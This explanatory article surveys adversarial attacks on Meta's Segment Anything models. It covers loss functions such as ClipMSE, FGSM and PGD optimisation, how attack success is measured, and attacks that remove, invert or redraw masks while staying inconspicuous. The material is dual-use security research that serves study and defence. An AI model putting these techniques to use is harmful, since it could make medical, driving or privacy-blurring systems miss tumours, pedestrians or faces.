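# Adversarial mask removal attacks on promptable image segmentation models

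## What is a promptable segmentation model, and what does it mean to remove a mask?

Image segmentation is the task of outlining the objects in a picture, pixel by pixel. A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt indicating an object, and returns a mask, which is the set of pixels it assigns to that object. The prompt can be a click on the object, a box around it, a rough mask or, in the newest models, a short phrase. The best-known examples are Meta's Segment Anything Models: SAM (April 2023), SAM 2 (August 2024) and SAM 3 (November 2025). All three are free to download, and the family's uses include photo editing, data labelling, medical imaging and satellite image analysis.

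Like other neural networks, these models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker can change an image's pixel values by tiny, carefully computed amounts so that the model returns a wrong mask, or no mask, for an object that is still clearly visible. The simplest such attack is mask removal. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023), the first study of adversarial attacks on SAM, counts a removal as successful if the mask after the attack is empty or much smaller in area than before.

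### One image through SAM

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, a model built from three parts. When a user clicks on a man's striped shirt in a photograph, SAM processes the photograph and the click separately before combining them.

The photograph goes to the image encoder, a large vision transformer that turns pixels into features. According to the *Supplementary material* (2023) to their paper, the software first rescales the image to fit within 1024×1024 pixels and pads the shorter side. The encoder then outputs a 64×64 grid in which each cell holds 256 numbers and represents 16×16 pixels. The encoder doesn't use the click, so it runs once per image and SAM reuses its output for every later prompt. This makes sense because the mask decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation.

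The prompt encoder turns the click into a vector of 256 numbers. This vector is the sum of a code for the click's position and a learned code for its type, which is whether it marks the object or something the mask should leave out. A box becomes two such vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right.

The mask decoder combines the prompt vectors and the image features, which update each other over two layers. The decoder then enlarges the feature grid fourfold and multiplies the features at each position by a vector that represents the mask. The result, scaled to the size of the image, is one raw score per pixel, called the mask logit. Pixels with a logit above zero belong to the mask, and the rest are background.

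Mask removal depends on that threshold at zero. A pixel with a logit of 0.1 is as much a part of the mask as one with a logit of 12, but a much smaller drop in its logit removes it. Background pixels usually have logits well below zero; Zhang and colleagues found values of around −10. To empty a mask, an attacker has to push every positive logit below zero.

A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the man wearing it, so SAM computes three candidate masks for a single click, typically a whole object, a part and a subpart. It also predicts a quality score for each mask, which estimates how well the mask overlaps the object it covers, and an application can keep the candidate with the highest score. If an attacker empties only the shirt mask, the mask of the man may therefore replace it. When the user gives several prompts, SAM instead returns a single mask from a fourth output.

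SAM also has an automatic mode, usually called "segment everything", which needs no user. The software lays a regular grid of points over the image, prompts the model with each point in turn and filters the resulting masks. When Meta used this mode to produce SAM's training data, it used a grid of 32×32 points, plus further grids on zoomed-in crops, and about 100 masks per image remained after filtering. The filters kept a mask only if its predicted quality was at least 88% and it was stable, meaning that thresholding the logits at −1 and at +1 gave masks that overlapped by at least 95%. Another step removed duplicates. In this mode, a mask that isn't empty can therefore still disappear if its predicted quality falls below the threshold or its edge becomes too soft.

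### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 added

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to video. A user clicks on an object in one frame, and the model follows it through the others. The model keeps a memory bank of features and masks from recent frames and from frames that had a prompt, and it mixes this memory into the features of the current frame before the mask decoder runs. SAM was designed for clicks that always land on an object, but objects in a video can pass behind a tree or leave the picture, so SAM 2 has an extra output that predicts whether the object is visible in the frame. Both additions matter to an attacker. In particular, a spoiled mask can enter the memory and affect later frames. On a single image the memory is empty, and SAM 2 behaves like SAM, though with a different image encoder.

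Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or a box around one example, SAM 3 finds and outlines every matching object in an image. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call this new task promptable concept segmentation. The model still accepts clicks and boxes for a single object. Its image detector and video tracker share one image encoder. The detector proposes candidate masks, each with its own score, and multiplies every score by a presence score, which estimates whether the concept is in the image at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, point out that this matters for attacks because SAM 3 can discard a candidate even when its outline is good. In March 2026, Meta released a drop-in replacement that mainly speeds up video by tracking up to 16 objects in one pass.

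### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $x$ to spoil a model's output. To keep the change hard to notice, the attacker moves no pixel value by more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$). This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value in the image. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 is then the smallest step the file can record, and 8/255, the default of Zhang and colleagues, is eight such steps.

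Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose that a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same. A picture at SAM's input size has about 3.1 million colour values, so at 8/255 the total moves by almost 100,000 times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and if all the weights are of similar size, it typically moves the total by only about 56 times that weight. SAM is not a linear model, so the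 ratio is only illustrative, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

Their method for finding a perturbation follows directly. Training a network means computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), every pixel value then moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases a chosen loss $L$:

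$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This takes one step and uses about as much compute as one step of training. But the gradient describes the model only near the original image, so after a jump of 8/255 it may well point the wrong way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

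$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel value of 100 (out of 255) rises to 108 in four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign at the sixth step, the value drops to 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make this correction. Zhang and colleagues use this budget and step size, with ten steps, for their standard attack on SAM.

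### The attack as an optimisation problem

FGSM and PGD are two ways of solving the same problem. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, state it for promptable models as follows, with $f(x, P)$ for the mask that the model returns for image $x$ and prompts $P$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta, P),\, f(x, P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{w \times h \times c}$$

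The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the new output differ as much as possible from the old one, while keeping the change within the budget and the result a valid image of width $w$ and height $h$ with $c$ colour channels. The choice of $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. Work on SAM usually uses the largest change to any pixel value, as above.

The attacker defines "differ" by choosing $L$, and most of the inventiveness in this field goes into that choice. For mask removal, $L$ has to grow as the logits inside the mask fall. One option is the negative sum of all positive logits. Zhang and colleagues use a loss called ClipMSE, which pushes the logits below zero by a safety margin. Other choices of $L$ enlarge the mask, move it or replace it with a shape the attacker chooses.

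PGD is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points within the perturbation budget on each of several test images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggests that better solutions are at least hard to find with gradients. But they tested classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs, which are very different from SAM. Croce and Hein consider their own 100 steps a small amount of computation, because serious tests of robustness often use thousands. A successful attack therefore shows that a model is vulnerable at that epsilon, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was stopped too early.

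### No label to flip

The classic target of adversarial attacks is an image classifier, which assigns a label to a picture. Success is easy to define as a wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. Ordinary semantic segmentation similarly assigns a class such as road, sky or pedestrian to every pixel, and the attacker tries to make the model misclassify as many pixels as possible.

SAM marks a shirt as one object but doesn't label it as a shirt, so an attacker has no label to change and can only change which pixels the mask includes. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose mask removal as the basic goal. They compare it to an untargeted attack on a classifier, where any wrong answer will do, and they compare forcing SAM to output a particular mask to a targeted attack, where the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. The difference from a classifier is slightly smaller for SAM 3,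 since a phrase used as a prompt is a kind of label, but the model still outputs only whether and where the named thing appears.

The other difference is that a promptable model's output depends on the prompt as well as the picture. It has as many outputs per picture as there are places to click, whereas a classifier has only one. The same pixel can belong to the shirt after one click and to the background after the next, and a perturbation that removes the mask for a click on the shirt may not affect the mask for a click on the man's hat. Croce and Hein note that a user could get around such an attack by prompting differently. An attacker who cannot foresee the prompt has to find a perturbation that works for many prompts, or distort the features from the image encoder, which are the same whatever the user clicks on.

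### What the attacker knows

An attack is white-box if the attacker can compute gradients through the target model and black-box if not. Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer. They compute the perturbation on a source model they can access and then try it on the target model, hoping that both fail in the same way. White-box access is unlikely for many commercial systems, but it is quite realistic for SAM because Meta publishes the weights, so attackers can download the same model that unmodified deployments use. White-box access becomes less realistic once a company has retrained the model on its own data.

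The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only what an attacker knows about the model, so they can mislead on their own when applied to promptable models. The attacker may also not know the prompt, or may not know the image and so want a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any image it is added to. Even the task may differ, as when a perturbation computed on an image classifier is tried on SAM, or one computed on SAM is tried on a medical model derived from it. Any of these conditions can occur together. Wang and colleagues have full access to SAM 3, which makes their attack white-box, but they compute one pattern and test it on images they did not use to compute it. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) goes further, using one perturbation for frames from different videos and for point, box and text prompts.

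How much of this knowledge an attacker has depends on who the attacker is. Ravi and colleagues name autonomous vehicles and robotics among the applications that need video segmentation, and medical imaging among the fields that already use SAM. An attacker might want a model to miss a pedestrian in the road or a tumour in a scan. Meta's online demo for SAM 3 has templates for pixelating faces and number plates, according to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), and removing the mask there would leave a face visible. But changing every pixel by 8/255 requires access to the image file somewhere between the camera and the model. That is conceivable in a hospital network but much harder in a moving car, where an attacker would more likely have to put a physical object into the scene, and the changes it made to the image would not be bound by a per-pixel limit of this kind.

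The owner of a picture has the easiest access to it and may want to stop others from cutting people or objects out of the image. The owner can alter the file before posting it, but doesn't know which model a stranger will use or where the stranger will click. This defensive use therefore depends entirely on the alteration transferring to other models and click positions.

### Measuring how much of a mask is gone

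The standard measure of overlap between two masks $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical masks score 1 and masks without a common pixel score 0. The mean over a set of test cases is the mIoU, and the lower it is after an attack, the stronger the attack. Suppose that an attacker tries four images, in each of which the clean mask, the one that the model returns before the attack, covers 1,000 pixels:

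| Image | Mask after the attack (pixels) | Overlap with clean mask (pixels) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| C | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| D | 900 | 900 | 0.90 |

The mIoU is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.25. A low mIoU like this is evidence that the attack damaged the masks, but not necessarily that it removed them. Images B and C both have an IoU of 0.05, but the mask in B has almost disappeared, while the mask in C has grown to twenty times its size. The second case is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues also made SAM return an entire image as a single mask.

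The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack worked, so it depends on what counts as success. In the example, the rate is 25% if the mask must be empty, 50% if it must shrink to less than a tenth of its former area, and 75% if an IoU below 0.5 is enough. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "much smaller area" in their definition without specifying a number.

The score also depends on which mask serves as the reference. Zhang and colleagues compare the mask after the attack with the model's own clean mask, so an unattacked image scores exactly 1. Croce and Hein compare it with an outline drawn by human annotators. With a single click per object, SAM reached an mIoU of 59.86% against these outlines on their test images before any attack. A score of 0.5 would therefore mean the loss of half the overlap in the first case but a fairly mild disturbance in the second.

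## How does an attack remove the mask for one known prompt?

Removing a mask is easiest when the attacker knows the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues began with this case in 2023. Their method, Attack-SAM, assumes that the attacker has the image, SAM's weights and the exact position of the user's click. It runs FGSM or PGD, both already standard algorithms, on that one image and click with a new loss function.

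### Deriving the loss

To empty the mask, Zhang and colleagues wanted large logits to count for more than small ones, and they wanted every logit to end up clearly negative. Minimising the sum of the positive logits would not achieve this, because that loss pushes as hard on a logit of 0.1 as on one of 12, which has much further to fall, and it stops pushing at zero. A pixel could then end up at −0.1, and the next step of the attack, or the rounding when the attacker saves the file, might lift it back into the mask.

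The squared distance to a negative threshold does both. With $y_i$ for the logit of pixel $i$ and $\theta$ for the threshold, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_i (y_i - \theta)^2$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\theta$ to −10, the usual level of SAM's background logits. A fully successful attack therefore gives the object's pixels the same scores as ordinary background.

The trouble is that a squared distance grows in both directions. A pixel at −14 is safely out of the mask, yet this loss treats it as an error of 4. ClipMSE corrects this by raising every logit below the threshold to the threshold before measuring the distance:

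$$L_{\text{ClipMSE}} = \sum_i (\max(y_i, \theta) - \theta)^2$$

An example with four pixels shows the difference. The gradient of a squared distance is twice the distance, and because the attacker is minimising the loss, a positive gradient pushes the value down.

| Logit | Squared error | Its gradient | ClipMSE | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 256 | 32 | 256 | 32 |
| 1 | 121 | 22 | 121 | 22 |
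| −4 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| −14 | 16 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 429 | | 413 | |

Both losses push hardest on the pixel at 6 and keep pushing on the pixel at −4, which is already outside the mask. They differ only at −14, where plain squared error raises the logit towards −10 and ClipMSE has zero gradient.

This matters mainly because the attacker can't adjust each logit separately. Each colour value they change in the picture affects many logits at once, so the pulls add up. Suppose after a few steps 90 pixels have reached −14 and ten are still in the mask with a logit of 1. Under plain squared error, the 90 pull upwards with a total of 720 and the ten pull downwards with a total of 220. If all the logits responded equally to a change in the picture, the next step would raise them, even though the mask isn't empty yet. Under ClipMSE, only the downward pull of 220 remains.

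### How much of the mask is left

Zhang and colleagues tested both losses with randomly chosen clicks and their standard settings (a budget of 8/255, and ten steps of 2/255 for PGD). The mIoU with the model's own clean masks fell from 1 to these values:

| Loss | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| ClipMSE | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Clipping makes almost no difference to FGSM but cuts the remaining overlap under PGD by more than two thirds. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single step can hardly take a logit below −10, so there is little to clip. Some background logits are presumably already below −10, but a logit of −11 pulls upwards with a strength of only 2. The harmful pull builds up as PGD drives the logits of more pixels below −10.

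The original results don't include the number of image-click pairs behind each average, so the later reruns are useful. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, ran Attack-SAM on 200 images with ViT-B, the smallest of SAM's three image encoders. Their test was harder than the original because they computed each perturbation for a click at the centre of a rectangle and then clicked at a random point inside it. The mIoU still fell to 0.21 at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.04 at 8/255. Doubling the budget to 16/255 barely lowered it further.

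Zhang and colleagues mainly tested clicks. They refer readers to an appendix for boxes, but the paper as posted online has no appendix. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of SAM*, supply the missing figures. This team, which shares four members with the Attack-SAM team, used the ClipMSE loss with 20 PGD steps, eight budgets and all three encoder sizes. For ViT-H, the largest encoder, the mIoU was as follows:

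| Budget | Click, FGSM | Click, PGD | Box, FGSM | Box, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3/255 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 1/255 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3/255 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 8/255 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

A change of 0.3/255 is too small for an ordinary image file to store, but it already halves the overlap for clicks. Raising FGSM's budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowers the mIoU for clicks only from 0.52 to 0.46, whereas PGD nearly empties the masks. A larger encoder offers little protection. At 8/255, the mIoU for clicks was 0.02 with the larger ViT-H and practically zero with ViT-B, and at 0.3/255 ViT-H did slightly worse than ViT-B.

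For box prompts, Qiao and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the clean mask that is still in the mask after the attack. It was about 1% with PGD at 8/255 on ViT-H, so the low overlap can't come from masks that kept the object and spread into its surroundings. New masks beside the object could in principle explain it, but the loss penalizes these because it covers every pixel in the image and any new positive logit raises it.

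In this table, boxes are easier to attack than clicks. Qiao and colleagues computed their perturbations for the very boxes they tested. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD can break the mask from a click but not the mask from a box, but it gives this as an example of poor transfer between types of prompt, so the two results need not conflict. A box is therefore no defence against an attacker who knows it, but it may be a good one against an attacker who expected a click. Zhang and colleagues went on to attack many clicks at once, to shift and flip masks, and to try perturbations made on an image classifier.

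All these figures are for the first SAM. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which presents an attack on SAM 2, argues that attacks built for SAM cannot be applied directly to SAM 2 because it handles video and has a different architecture. This argument is strong for video, where the memory of earlier frames can restore an object, but weaker for a single image, because ClipMSE needs only a logit for each pixel, which SAM 2 also produces.

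For SAM 3, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* again uses the squared distance to a negative target, but applies it to the detector's confidence that the object is present instead of to the pixels of its mask. The formula has no clipping, so it pulls a confidence that has fallen below the target back up toward the target, which is still negative.

### Maximising SAM's own training loss

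An attacker doesn't need a new loss at all. Training minimises a loss that measures how wrong a mask is, so an attacker can take the same loss and maximise it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, did this in the same month as Attack-SAM. SAM's training loss combines two parts, focal loss and Dice loss, in a ratio of 20 to 1. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for a pixel, the focal loss for that pixel is

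$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 2. The factor in front makes the loss very small for pixels that the model already gets right, so that training concentrates on the difficult ones. Dice loss is one minus a measure of overlap between the predicted mask $A$ and the correct mask $B$:

$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

In training, a soft version with probabilities takes the place of the hard pixel counts.

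Any kind of error increases this loss, so maximising it lowers logits inside the object, as ClipMSE does, but also raises logits outside it. In the paper's examples, PGD made the mask of a train window grow beyond the window and removed large parts of a building's mask. The attack therefore tests whether SAM can be made to fail, but it is a poor test of whether an object's mask can be removed.

Focal loss is also an odd choice for an attacker. Suppose the four pixels from the table above all belong to the object. Lowering a pixel's logit raises the focal loss, but the rate is less than one ten-millionth at a logit of 6, 0.05 at a logit of 1, and about 1 at both −4 and −14. The attack therefore pushes hardest on pixels that have already left the mask and hardly at all on those most firmly inside it. Dice loss helps a little because its gradient is largest for undecided pixels, but that gradient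 is also small where the model is confident.

Huang and colleagues attacked ViT-H with ten steps of 1/255, using one click per image. On 11,186 images from SAM's training data, PGD at 8/255 reduced the mIoU from 0.95 to 0.61. Most of the difference between this result and the 0.05 of Attack-SAM comes from the scoring. They average the IoU of the object with that of the background. The object's IoU fell from 0.91 to 0.23, but the background still scored 0.98 after the attack. Even if every mask had disappeared, the average would have stayed close to 0.5.

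Huang and colleagues' test is also stricter in one respect, because it counts only the candidate mask that best matches the reference outline among those SAM produces for a click. An attack therefore gets no credit for spoiling one candidate if another good one remains. A real application has no reference outline and must rely on SAM's own quality scores, so it might not find the remaining good mask.

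To compare losses directly, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with mean squared error on KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. They used 200 images, on which SAM's IoU for the object was 0.60 before any attack. With PGD it fell to these values:

| Budget | Training loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 2/255 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 4/255 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
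| 8/255 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The training loss makes a slightly stronger attack than squared error at small budgets and a clearly weaker one at 8/255. Their gradients may explain this, though Huang and colleagues didn't test it. With a small budget, an attacker does best to flip the undecided pixels, where the training loss has its largest gradients. With a large budget, the attacker can also flip the confident pixels, where squared error has its largest gradients.

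### Inverting the mask inside a fixed box

In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) tried to go further and invert the mask, so that the object becomes background and the background becomes object. They chose 100 photographs of single people from SAM's training data and used a word such as "person" as the prompt. SAM's public code doesn't accept words, so they used LangSAM, a program in which a separate detector, Grounding DINO, turns the word into a box and passes the box to SAM.

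The attack used the box from the clean image, so any damage to the mask must come from SAM and not from the detector. This also means the experiment isn't really a test of text prompts. In normal use, Grounding DINO would process the altered image too, and it might draw a different box or none.

Their first attack, which they call FGSM*, repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \|\sigma(y) - Y\|_2^2\right)$$

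where $\sigma$ turns the logits $y$ into probabilities between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is the mask that the attacker wants. Each step changes colour values by 1 out of 255. There is no fixed budget, so the total change varies from image to image.

Their second method, the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), is meant to be less noticeable. At each step it changes only the 2,653 colour values with the largest gradients, each by 5 out of 255. That is less than 0.1% of the values in a picture at SAM's input size. If FIGA changed only one value per step, it would be the same as an older and much slower attack called JSMA, and if it changed all of them, it would be FGSM.

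| Attack | IoU, "person" | IoU, "human" | IoU, "man" | Mean squared change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM* | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 13 | 12 |
| FIGA | 1.7% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 7 | 254 |

Jankowski and colleagues computed the perturbations for "person" and then tried the same pictures with the other two words. FIGA loses much more of its effect than FGSM*, probably because a different word can lead to a slightly different box.

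Whether FIGA's changes are less noticeable than those of FGSM* depends on the measure. FIGA's mean squared change is about half that of FGSM*, and both are small compared with 64, the result of moving every value by 8. But FIGA can select the same value repeatedly and move it across the whole range from 0 to 255 in 51 steps, so its largest change is about 254 on average, some thirty times what a budget of 8/255 allows. Jankowski and colleagues describe the changes as invisible, but they support this with example pictures, not a test on viewers.

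When Jankowski and colleagues added random noise to the attacked pictures, FIGA's effect also dropped suddenly, while FGSM* on average kept working under noise about as strong as its own perturbation. Websites often recompress uploaded pictures, so people posting online have more reason to trust FGSM*, although random noise only roughly approximates compression.

The low IoU means the original masks are gone, but it doesn't prove that inverted masks replaced them, because an empty mask scores just as low. Both outcomes occurred with boxes when Croce and Hein attacked the image encoder. Some of the resulting masks were almost empty, and others covered the part of the box outside the object. To show that the inversion worked, Jankowski and colleagues would also have had to measure the overlap with the inverted mask.

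The same team's attacks largely failed without access to SAM's gradients. SIMBA, which only queries the model and observes its output, left an IoU of 67% for "person". EBAD, which computes its perturbations on other segmentation models, left 96%. Both changed the pictures far more than FGSM* did, with mean squared changes of about 2,900 and 29,500. Jankowski and colleagues suspect that EBAD's source models were too unlike SAM, which has 636 million parameters, compared with 44.5 million for one of the networks they used.

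## How can an attack alter a mask and keep the result plausible?

An empty mask is easy to notice. A user who clicks on a dog and gets no mask will probably click again, and software that expects a liver in every abdominal scan can flag its absence. An attacker who wants the error to go unnoticed has to keep something looking normal, but papers on segmentation attacks use "plausible", "inconspicuous" and "stealthy" for different properties. These terms can mean that the altered image looks like the original, that the masks of other objects stay the same, that the false mask has the shape of a real object, or that the model works normally until a certain pattern appears in the image. An attack can meet one of these criteria and none of the others.

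### Keeping the image the same

The perturbation budget limits how much colour values can change, which is meant to keep the perturbation invisible but doesn't guarantee it. A change of 8/255 disappears in grass but may show up as faint grain in a clear sky. Papers on SAM attacks mostly rely on example pictures to show that a perturbation is invisible.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, did measure how similar their altered images were to the originals. Their attack, BadSeg, adds a small trigger pattern to the image, such as a partly transparent circle on a car. For the version that makes the model label cars as road, they report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. This ratio is a logarithmic form of the mean squared change, and higher values mean smaller changes. An attack that moved every colour value by 8 out of 255 would score about 30 decibels. But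 the score averages over the whole image, so it can stay high even when a small patch is clearly visible, just as FIGA's few extreme pixels left the mean squared change low.

### Keeping the other masks the same

The clearest attempt to leave the rest of a scene alone is older than SAM. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, call an attack inconspicuous if a person monitoring the system would not become suspicious at a quick look. The output therefore has to look mostly as that person would expect. To hide pedestrians from a conventional network, they take the network's own output and keep every label except "pedestrian". They fill each hole with the label of the nearest remaining pixel, often road or pavement, and use the result as the target. The attacker then minimises

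$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\Big\{\omega \sum_{i \in I_o} J_i + (1-\omega) \sum_{i \in I_{bg}} J_i\Big\}$$

where $J_i$ is the classification loss of pixel $i$ with respect to the target, $I_o$ is the set of pedestrian pixels, $I_{bg}$ is everything else, and $I$ is the whole image. With $\omega = 1$ the attacker cares only about hiding pedestrians, and with $\omega = 0$ only about leaving the background alone.

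Metzen and colleagues averaged the gradient of this loss over a set of training images to compute universal perturbations, which removed the pedestrians from the output and left the rest mostly unchanged. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a similar result with perturbations computed separately for each image. In its examples, the other classes stayed completely intact, and the paper calls the resulting segmentation "plausible but wrong".

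This recipe needs a change to work on SAM, because SAM's output covers only one prompt at a time. If the prompt is a click on a man's shirt, his hat is already background in the output. Holding the hat's pixels at their clean values in that output prevents stray pieces of mask from appearing there, but it doesn't protect the mask that a click on the hat would return. To protect that mask, the attacker has to include that click in the loss.

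The following loss, which is an illustration and not taken from a published attack, does this:

$$L = \sum_{i \in M} (\max(y_i, \theta) - \theta)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} (z_j - z_j^{\text{clean}})^2$$

The first part is ClipMSE, restricted to the shirt's clean mask $M$, with $y_i$ for the logits after a click on the shirt and $\theta = -10$. The second part holds the logits $z_j$ after a click on the hat at their clean values, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Suppose that the attacker has to choose between two perturbations, and consider one pixel on the shirt, one on the hat and one on the wall behind:

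| | Shirt pixel | Hat pixel | Wall pixel | Removal part | Preservation part | $L$ with $\lambda = 1$ | $L$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 8 | −10 | 256 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Perturbation A | −10 | −2 | −7 | 0 | 109 | 109 | 10.9 |
| Perturbation B | −4 | 7 | −9 | 36 | 2 | 38 | 36.2 |

Perturbation A pushes the shirt pixel all the way to the threshold but also removes the hat pixel from the hat's mask. Perturbation B removes the shirt pixel by a smaller margin and doesn't affect the hat. The attacker prefers B when $\lambda = 1$ and A when $\lambda = 0.1$.

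The second part is stricter than it needs to be. If the hat pixel's logit rose from 8 to 12, the mask would not change, but the loss would go up by 16. Metzen and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2017. All pixels share the same perturbation, so a gradient that makes a correct pixel even more certain can interfere with one that would fix a wrong pixel. They therefore set the loss to zero for every pixel that the network already assigns to the desired class with a confidence above 0.75. ClipMSE ignores pixels below its threshold for much the same reason. In SAM, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a logit of about 1.1, so under this rule the hat pixel would add nothing to the loss unless its logit fell below that value.

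Plain ClipMSE has no term for other prompts. In Attack-SAM, removing the mask for one click also shrank the masks for other clicks on the same picture. This helps an attacker who doesn't know where the user will click, but it is unwanted when the goal is to hide a single object.

### Consistency as something to destroy

Papers also use the word "consistency" for both the thing an attack protects and the thing it breaks, which makes abstracts easy to misread. Metzen and colleagues' background term protects the rest of the output. In several newer attacks, consistency is the target:

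- Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start from the pixels about which a conventional network is least confident and spread the perturbation to more confident ones. They describe the effect as disrupting semantic consistency.
- *FSPGD* (2025) has one loss term that makes the features of separate objects of the same class less alike, and another that moves features away from their clean values. Both terms do damage, and neither holds anything in place.
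- In *CrACK* (2026), consistency means agreement between vision models that work together, and the attack breaks that agreement.
- The attack on SAM 2 in *Vanish into Thin Air* disturbs the consistency between consecutive video frames, as Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) note in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*.

An attacker has reason to preserve spatial consistency to avoid detection. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) found that spatial consistency differs between attacked and ordinary images, and proposed using this difference to detect attacks. An attack that scrambles the output may therefore be easier to detect than one that changes a single object.

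### Making SAM draw a chosen mask

Many attacks on SAM don't try to produce a believable shape. Long and colleagues, for example, give disrupting the shape of the mask as their objective. Attack-SAM did try, and the change it needed was small. To enlarge a mask, Zhang and colleagues replaced the negative threshold with a positive one, $\theta_+$, and clipped from the other side:

$$L = \sum_i (\min(y_i, \theta_+) - \theta_+)^2$$

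Minimising this raises every logit that is still below $\theta_+$. It is how they got SAM to return an entire image as one mask.

To produce a mask of a particular shape, the attacker uses both thresholds at once, setting a positive target for pixels inside the wanted mask and a negative target for all others. *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023) gives Attack-SAM's values as 40 and −10. With a squared distance, these values make the attack push harder to add pixels than to remove them. The gradient has magnitude 100 for a background pixel at −10 that should join the mask, but 32 for an object pixel at 6 that should leave it.

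Zhang and colleagues worked up from simple changes to arbitrary ones:

| Wanted mask | What the example pictures show |
|---|---|
| The original, copied or moved elsewhere | Both work, but moving is harder because the old mask has to go |
| The original, flipped horizontally or vertically | Works, with or without the old mask |
| A circle or square at a random position | A click on a dog returns the circle or square |
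| The mask for another click on the same image | A click on a dog returns a person's legs, plus part of the dog |
| A mask from another image | A click on a dog returns the outline of a cow |

The imbalance between the two thresholds could explain why parts of the dog remain, though Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this explanation. They also mention small specks of mask in places where they wanted none. These specks could reveal the attack, but an application that deletes small disconnected pieces would remove them from the false mask.

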